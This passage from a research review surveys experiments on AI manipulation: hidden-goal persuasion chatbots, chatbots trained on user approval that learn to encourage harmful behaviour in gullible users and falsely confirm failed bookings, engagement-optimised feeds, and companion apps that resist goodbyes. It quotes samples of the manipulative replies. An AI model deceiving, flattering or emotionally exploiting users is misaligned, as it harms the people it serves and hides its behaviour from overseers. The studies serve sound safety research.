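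The researchers then asked people to act. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could invest a smaller bonus using their chosen strategy, and in the health experiments, they could give up some or all of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table gives the share of people who took each action. The rows about changing sides include only people whose initial opinion went against the goal of the model or the cards.

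| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to the campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Changed their preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Changed their preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
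| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The models changed beliefs more than they changed actions. Their effect on donations was too small to rule out chance, and they had no detectable effect on spending in the health experiments. They had the most effect in finance, perhaps because people knew nothing about the invented funds and a conversation helped them understand the choice. If so, some of the change was ordinary learning. The table compares the models with cards that were themselves one-sided, so it understates the models' effect compared with giving people no arguments at all.

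Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit to action on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. An experiment on British volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how a product will affect people elsewhere.

The researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. These figures are approximate because the judging model was 95% accurate on clear cases but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones.

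More manipulation did not lead to much more persuasion. The researchers assigned people to the two models at random, so comparing them is a fair test of the instructions. The instructions more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative tactics, but 49% of people changed sides with them and 46% without them, a difference that could be chance. The explicit instructions did help in the health experiments, where the model with only a hidden goal did badly. Participants there found the chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

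Akbulut and colleagues also found that people whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Attacks on an opposing group and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information were associated with more changes of mind. These are corrected results, issued after they found an error in how they had filtered the data.

Guilt and fear may backfire, but the correlations don't establish this because the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random. A model might appeal to fear only after someone has rejected its first three arguments, so stubborn people would hear more of these appeals and still not be persuaded. The researchers also tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without adjusting for how many they tried, so some of the correlations may be flukes. The results may also not apply to AI companions, since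 being told that you're failing your country by opposing a rail line is quite unlike hearing from a companion of two years that it will miss you.

Two other studies used personal decisions, where emotions matter more. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people make financial and emotional decisions with help from an AI system. Shen and colleagues report that people moved towards harmful options when their assistant had a hidden manipulative objective. The hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies. DeepMind's policy results and most of its finance results show the same pattern, although the decisions were quite different.

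The experiment by Shen and colleagues came closer to emotional targeting. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o. One option was the message about loneliness mentioned earlier, and for this option the researchers measured how much people came to believe that AI can provide emotional support. The model had a harmful hidden goal (such as increasing dependence), a beneficial hidden goal, or no hidden goal. Some versions of the model also received a profile of the participant's personality, moral values and aims in life.

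The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful goal. Ratings changed by nearly 16 points on average, but this counts changes in either direction, including those from people who simply placed the slider differently the second time. The median change was close to zero. A smaller replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost the same average.

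Shen and colleagues then had four language models read the conversations and predict each person's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores clearly improved only one model's predictions and slightly worsened those of the best model. This supports the idea that a conversation already contains much of the information a model can use. They also tested four existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Nearly all the scores from these methods were unrelated to how much people changed their minds, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14. A company that checks its chatbot for manipulative phrases could easily miss the conversations that influence people most.

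### Warning people as it happens

If hidden influence works because people don't notice it, pointing it out should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the chat window named the manipulative tactics in the model's replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what hidden goal they might serve. These people moved 78% less towards the model's goal than people who saw an ordinary chat window.

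In early interviews, Smith and colleagues found that people ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation but read short labels beneath the messages. One interviewee felt the chatbot was pushing but couldn't tell how until reading the labels. The first chatbot was so blatant that people could tell what it was trying to do and had little use for the labels, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

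The size of the effect suggests that much of the original influence depended on people not knowing the chatbot's goal. This makes the influence look more like manipulation than rational persuasion, at least to philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence. However, sensible people also give less weight to a sound argument when they learn that the speaker has an ulterior motive. Everyone in the experiment talked to a harmful model, so the results can't show whether the labels helped people spot bad advice or merely made them distrust all the model's advice. People who saw the labels also rated the model as less reliable and its advice as harder to act on. A test using a chatbot designed to help users, with some incorrect labels, would help to show whether the labels improved people's judgement or only reduced their trust.

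Such labels would be harder to use outside the laboratory. A company that had secretly set its chatbot to increase dependence would be unlikely to label the results. An independent tool would have to infer the goal from the conversation, which would probably be difficult, since existing detectors fail to predict influence.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of these conversations lasted a few minutes, whereas people can use an app every day for years. The experiments therefore probably underestimate manipulation, since small changes can add up and a system has time to discover what works on a particular person. But most of the researchers measured beliefs immediately, when the effect was largest, which could lead them to overestimate it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half of the effect had gone within a month. People may also get used to a tactic after meeting it many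 times, which would weaken its effect.

Using paid volunteers probably makes the effects look larger. They have agreed to concentrate on the task, and most studies require a minimum number of exchanges, whereas someone at home can stop at any time. Some volunteers will also guess what the researchers hope to see and adjust their ratings to match. Such guessing is less of a problem for purchases and donations, where the effects were smaller. The Facebook and advertising experiments avoid it because people didn't know they were taking part, and they found some of the smallest absolute changes.

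The effect of the low stakes is harder to judge. People may give in more easily over an imaginary fund than over their own savings, in which case the experiments overestimate the danger for most of the population. But researchers cannot ethically try to push someone in crisis towards a harmful decision, and Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme situations. The results may therefore underestimate the danger to the most vulnerable people, who would be the most useful targets for a system that exploits emotions.

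No participant in the chatbot experiments had any emotional history with the system. A stranger has little basis for a guilt appeal, so the results almost certainly underestimate the effects of companion apps. The farewell experiments with those apps come closer to real use. Underestimates are also more likely because the models were fixed during each experiment, unlike systems that learn from each response, and because many of them dated from 2025 or earlier.

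No experiment measured people's moods as they changed and randomly varied whether the system could use the measurements. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether systems will use models of emotion to manipulate behaviour. A chatbot may detect distress in a message and adapt its reply, but researchers can't tell how much this adds to the chatbot's influence unless they vary it separately. If momentary mood strongly affects which messages work, the experiments underestimate how much a system that could measure mood would influence people. The underestimate is very small if mood matters little or if the system measures it as poorly as phones and watches do.

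Researchers could test emotional targeting by dividing an app's users into three groups. The first would get messages chosen to suit their own estimated mood, the second would get messages chosen to suit someone else's, and the third would get the same plain message. Comparing the first two groups would show whether matching messages to a user's estimated mood affected behaviour, and comparing the first with the third would show whether the targeting was worthwhile for the company.

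The less accurately a system detects moods, the more people such an experiment needs. In the invented example of the companion app, a loneliness detector that was right 80% of the time raised the share of users who stayed from 20% to 23.2%. Researchers could detect that rise with about 2,500 people in each group. If the app detected loneliness in strangers only as well as the system in the phone and watch study detected sadness, the share would rise to just 20.12%, and researchers would need about 1.8 million people in each group. At £3 a person, that experiment would cost a university some £16 million, while a company with a large app could run it on its own users for almost nothing.

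## Experiments that train systems on human responses

In training experiments, researchers choose an objective, such as approval or sales, train a system on responses from real or simulated people, and see which strategies it learns. In most of the persuasion experiments, by contrast, researchers wrote the messages or told a model which tactics to use. Training experiments test more directly whether systems will use models of emotion to manipulate behaviour, because nobody tells the system to manipulate anyone.

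### Steering people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) give the fullest demonstration on real people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. For each of three online games, they recorded people playing an ordinary version, then trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from the earlier ones. The network summarised a player's history in at most ten numbers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the "adversary", against this model of a player, since training it on people would have taken far too many games. Finally, new people played against the adversary.

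In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary's objective was to make people choose one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make the target pay better. Even so, the 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

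In simulated games, one of the adversary's tactics was to reward the target square until the player settled on it, then use up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. With players who tried the other square once, got nothing and went straight back, the adversary put a reward on that square just after they had left it. These tactics were fitted to human habits, and the same adversary achieved only 55% against a standard learning algorithm.

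In the second game, players had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could change only the timing of the rare shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. It put more of them near the end, when people tended to make more mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A system can therefore exploit a weakness that people share without modelling any of them individually.

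The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal. It too built trust with large early repayments, but then shared the proceeds more evenly.

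These games include modelling, optimisation and influence, but they differ greatly from everyday life. The stakes were a few cents, and the adversary controlled nearly everything that affected the player's choices. Nobody measured emotions. The model of the player in the trust game may have tracked something like growing confidence, though a running average of recent repayments might have worked just as well. *Attractor Inversion*, a later paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, replaced the original networks with ones that had only four internal units, which suggests that steering people in a narrow task does not require a detailed model of them. The paper also proposes a way to check whether a system's pattern of rewards is secretly steering its users.

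### Training chatbots for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied chatbots trained to get a thumbs-up from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

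The researchers trained chatbots in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Because users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The third chatbot advised people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, and learned to leave out the drawbacks. The fourth learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

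At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users prefer sound advice. A minority were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot received information implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice.

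Decision theory predicts this result. Suppose that 2 in every 100 users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98, and choosing the reply according to the user would please all 100. Knowing which users are gameable is therefore valuable, even though it changes the reply for very few people. Those two extra approvals were enough for training to find the targeted strategy, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned manipulation that added little to its reward.

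However, the chatbot responded to lasting traits that the researchers had written into its instructions. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also occurred when the users were not described as gullible, but the chatbot still needed some other difference to tell the two groups apart. Their experiment is good evidence that training for approval can produce selective manipulation, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would detect and exploit a passing mood.

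When the researchers had the chatbot reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. In some cases the reasoning also included the claim that deceiving users would benefit them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't establish that the chatbot had a plan to manipulate. But the results suggest that a company could not rely on finding an open admission of manipulation in the reasoning.

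### Reading vulnerability from the way people write

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models of different sizes. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The prompt still described the user's character in the therapy setting, but in the advice and politics settings the model had to infer it from the wording of the message.

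For the advice setting, the researchers scored how strongly each message seemed to seek validation and had a language model rewrite some messages to strengthen the contrast. In one example, an aspiring fashion model is "really considering" smoking to stay thin, and a trained chatbot praises the user's insight and replies, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". When a cautious new parent says a friend suggested that smoking might help with stress, the same chatbot suggests relaxation techniques and seeing a doctor.

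The researchers measured targeting, meaning how much more harmful the replies to gameable users became. Larger models showed less targeting in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting) but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. Further tests traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role as a therapist and the need to infer who was gameable. Greater ability may therefore make a model safer when the danger is explicit but more exploitative when the model has to make inferences. All 11 models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

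A desire for validation is closer to an emotional state than gullibility is, but the model may have learned only that encouragement earns approval when users write certain phrases. A better test would separate the need from the phrases. Some simulated users could want reassurance but write curtly, while others could send needy messages copied from somebody else. If the model used the earlier conversation to tell these users apart, it would probably be inferring something about the person. Removing its internal estimate of that need, as in the loneliness experiment proposed earlier, would then show whether the estimate affected its advice.

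### Safeguards during training

One of the two main safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company could have concluded that the safeguard had worked. These tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

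The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it sometimes changed the form of the manipulation. The booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Such remarks are harder to recognise as harmful than a false confirmation because they look like friendly advice.

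The training method also affects how easily a model learns to give harmful replies. Williams and colleagues gathered 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so even a rare harmful reply could influence the chatbot if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues instead had the model write five replies to each message and trained it on the differences in their scores. A well-behaved model seldom writes a harmful reply in so few attempts, so training has fewer chances to reinforce one. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this gave the models some protection, which disappeared when training used replies the model had not written.

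In the therapy setting, some of the larger models earned rewards as high as those of the more exploitative models while doing much less harm, because the simulated users also valued things like tone and a personal response. Manipulation is less likely to emerge if a kind reply pleases people just as much and is easier for the model to find.

### Competing for sales and votes

Training for commercial or political success can increase deception even when the system doesn't target individuals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for every product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, called text feedback,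 they also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its original version, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another language model judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
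|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the increases are tiny, such as Llama's rise from about 23 to about 27 misleading sales pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is Qwen's increase on social media from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

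Deception also can't explain most of the success. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, but its additional misleading pitches could account for only about 0.3 points, even if every one of them had won a contest that it would otherwise have lost. The model may have improved mainly by writing livelier pitches, and the false claims look more like a by-product of that style than a strategy on which the model depended. For example, one pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

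Campaign statements also became more emotional. The share containing populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou treat this rhetoric as a warning sign because it often relies on emotional slogans and sets "us" against "them". But every simulated voter saw the same two statements, and the majority decided which one won, so the models were learning what appeals to most voters and had no opportunity to tailor messages to an individual voter's emotions.

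When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation in sales rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The side effects of training therefore depend heavily on the audience the system is trained to please.

### Training on real users

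Meta has used data on people's clicks to train a model that writes adverts. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with past Facebook adverts that were identical except for their text. They used these to train one model to predict which text would attract more clicks, then trained a second model to write text that the first scored highly. In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 advertisers, they gave some the second model and the rest a model trained to imitate good adverts. The second model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

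This is a real gain on a large platform, but the published results don't measure deception or people's emotions. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, so they could reject a misleading one. The model wrote for the public as a whole, with no information about the person who would see the advert.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to training on feelings in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts, then used its predictions, alongside helpfulness and safety, as rewards for training a chatbot. In a live experiment, a small weight on the hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. On the researchers' own measures, helpfulness and safety declined as the reward for hearts rose.

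The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and some versions started to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the system had apparently learned to imitate the end of one. Exploiting this surface cue does not require estimating whether a particular user is happy. The companion app's guilt appeal instead discourages goodbyes, which suits an objective of more minutes of use rather than more hearts.

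Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% rise affects few conversations. Han and colleagues chose them partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. This is a correlation, so provoking extra hearts might not make anyone return. The persuasion training by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, is stronger evidence that training a system on people's responses can change what other people think, because the researchers measured those people's opinions afterwards.

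### Emotion as the objective

Some developers now reward models directly for their emotional effects. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a small language model to comfort simulated users. Each user was a larger language model with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the score at the end of the conversation was the small model's reward. Training raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2.

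A system can clearly learn to raise an emotion score when trained to do so. It is less certain that this one learned to improve human moods, because the same kind of simulated user both trained and tested it. The researchers report that the scores agree well with established measures of empathy, but they did not test the trained chatbot on distressed people. Their goal was to make users feel better, and they did not measure whether the chatbot comforted people by misleading them or making them dependent. Its instructions allowed it to aim either to improve a friend's mood or to make the relationship closer, and a companion-chatbot company might value the second aim for its own reasons.

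*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a companion model trained with one reward for empathy and another for a "captivating", humanlike style. *EvoEmo* (2025) evolves sequences of emotional expression for a language model that is bargaining over a price, keeping those that produce better deals. The evolved sequences increased both the buyer's savings and the share of negotiations that succeeded. The opponents were other language models, which may respond to displays of anger or disappointment because people do so in their training data, but a human seller might leave instead.

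### Whether simulated users are too easy to exploit

Experiments with simulated users are cheap and harm no one, but simulated users often behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and humans scored 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in coding and writing tasks, where simulators failed to reproduce some human behaviours and produced others that real users did not show.

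Simulated users may be easier to influence than real people. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports on an experiment that gave language models a game designed for people, in which players pay to uncover information before choosing a basket of prizes. The models were more easily swayed than people were by how the researchers presented the options, such as which one was the default. A chatbot trained on simulated users could therefore learn tricks that fail on people. El and Zou add that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might make a model less likely to produce them.

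Direct comparisons with real people give more reason to trust the simulations, and therefore to worry about the risk. In the game with two squares, the adversary got simulated players to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and real players 70%. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the win rate with simulated customers. However, these comparisons only measured success at the objective, and El and Zou did not test whether people were also drawn to the misleading pitches.

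The harmful advice is harder to check with real people, because it would be unethical to let a chatbot practise encouraging addicts to take drugs. The researchers also built the weakness into the simulated users in those experiments, for example by specifying that a user wants to drink and is looking for an excuse. Ratings from real people show a milder version of this weakness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Some models are sycophantic before training on approval begins, so that training isn't the only possible cause of sycophancy.

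Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. A model usually has little information about its raters, whereas a chatbot can learn a great deal about its users, so training on users' feedback gives it more opportunity to target individuals. The experiment with 2% of users showed that even when most users are sensible, training can produce a chatbot that exploits the rest.

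### Rewarding later outcomes

Many of the harmful strategies work because the model is rewarded before the user discovers the harm. For example, a user thanks the chatbot for confirming a booking, then finds out at the airport that it doesn't exist. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, similarly points out that immediate ratings reward affirmation, so a model can learn to endorse a frightened person's mistaken beliefs when it only needed to be supportive.

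*RLHS* (2025) tests a partial remedy. A language model simulates the consequences of the advice before anyone rates it, so the rating can take them into account. In three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction remained high. The method depends on accurate simulation, which is easier for the consequences of a purchase than for the gradual weakening of a friendship.

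Optimising for longer-term outcomes could also increase a system's incentive to change its users, as the theoretical argument predicts. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. However, they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. A delayed rating also doesn't help if the system has already changed what satisfies people, as when the lonely user in the earlier example stops missing others.

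## Deployed feeds, companion apps and assistants

Products in use are harder to interpret than training experiments, because outsiders can see what a product does but rarely how the company built it. If a companion app pleads with its users to stay, a designer may have instructed the model to plead. The pleading may instead be a side effect of optimising for session length, if the company tested several versions of the app and kept the one with the longest sessions, which happened to plead. Or the system may have learned a strategy, such as pleading only with users who seem lonely.

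### Feeds and adverts

The best-known example of a company estimating its users' emotions is Facebook. In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked internal document about young users in Australia and New Zealand, some only 14. The newspaper said the document described how Facebook could work out from posts, photographs and other activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and when they needed a confidence boost.

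Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that a researcher had used anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts. Such data could still help an advertiser. If teenagers in general feel worst on Sunday evenings, a company can buy adverts then without knowing how any particular teenager feels.

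In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. In one example she gave, a girl's deletion of a selfie was a cue to show her a beauty advert. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the testimony was false.

If Wynn-Williams is right, a designer intended this, and the software only had to supply the signal. A deleted selfie may be a better signal than anything the phone and watch studies used, because it is a specific event with a fairly obvious emotional meaning. But neither the document nor the testimony includes an experiment, so they can't show whether adverts timed this way sold more.

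Companies can also exploit feelings without estimating them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how dating platforms sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. Match Group, which used this practice, is now under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation.

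Research on feeds provides better evidence about side effects. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting whether each user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affected the feeds of 806 American users that February. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user to rate all the tweets from both sets in random order.

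Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random political tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a random one from the latest tweets about 70% of the time. Readers also felt angrier after the algorithm's selection, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets.

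When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm raised readers' happiness by 0.12 standard deviations, but it also raised their anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds to keep users coming back.

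The extra anger looks like a side effect of the objective. If angry tweets attract replies, an algorithm that predicts replies will favour them, even if nobody at the company wants more anger and the software has no estimate of the reader's mood. The audit did not test whether the algorithm had learned to target readers by their emotional state, for example by choosing angrier tweets for people who were already having a bad day.

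The audit also measured the feeds only briefly. If people have learned that angry tweets get more attention, they may write more of them, and the latest tweets would be angrier too. The audit would miss this part of the algorithm's effect. On the other hand, the effects on readers may fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

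The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and increased happiness. It also reduced hostility, but almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side were about as common as before, presumably because some people enjoy them.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The guilt appeal in the running example comes from research by De Freitas and colleagues, who first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They searched conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. In an earlier experiment on loneliness, the figure was 11.8%.

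Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. Part of this may be an artefact, since the researchers searched whole conversations and a long one has more places for "bye" to appear. Still, a goodbye is a convenient signal for a company because it comes just before the user leaves, and a program can recognise it without judging the user's mood.

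The researchers then tested six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They held 200 conversations with each app, for a total of 1,200 farewells. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. No human user was leaving, although the paper's summary calls the farewells "real". Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

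An early version of the paper put the share of manipulative replies at 43%. The latest version puts it at 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, which brings the share across all six apps down to 31%.

If users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations and 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, users get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The true rate could be quite different, because the researchers counted goodbyes in conversations that did not come from the five apps that used the tactics.

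De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. The table gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the apps, the average number of messages people sent after the reply, and how strongly other participants said they would consider leaving an app that used it. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

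| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Would consider leaving (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain farewell | None | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
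| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user by the arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The experiments involved more than 3,300 American adults. In the main one, 1,161 people talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. They then had to send a goodbye, received one of the replies at random, and could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. They were not told beforehand that they would earn a little extra for staying.

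Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. Appeals to the fear of missing out worked best and produced the widely reported 14-fold increase. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after these appeals, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone kept talking after a neutral farewell. The absolute gain was about three messages and 82 seconds.

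Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, those who saw the hook rated their enjoyment about the same as those who saw a neutral farewell, but rated their curiosity much higher, at about 68 out of 100 compared with 51. In the first experiment, people who felt angrier also tended to send more messages and write more words, but they did not stay longer, so they were probably sending a quick retort. The evidence about anger is weaker, because the researchers did not assign people to be angry and asked about feelings only after the conversation.

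Guilt did not explain the results either, even when the replies seemed designed to provoke it. People may feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. But when the researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, they found that about three quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% were courteous. One person suggested talking again after 8 p.m., after the chatbot had described grabbing their arm.

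The second experiment also compared five-minute and 15-minute conversations before the goodbye and found no difference in how well the curiosity hook worked, so the hook evidently does not require a relationship. Tactics that rely on guilt may be different, but the experiment did not test them or include anyone who had used a companion for months.

The risk to the company depends on the tactic. In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app and read one of the replies. Clinging and restraint made them more inclined to leave, to criticise the app to others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic was therefore among the least risky for the company, at least when people only imagined the situation.

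In a 2026 summary of the work, De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive a manipulative intent. This fits the earlier finding that labelling a chatbot's tactics reduced their influence, and it gives companies a reason to prefer tactics that users don't notice.

### Where the clinging comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or other training. Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without such replies. It is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health and, unlike the other five apps, sold no premium extras at the time. But six apps are too few to separate the effect of a business model from the many other differences between the apps.

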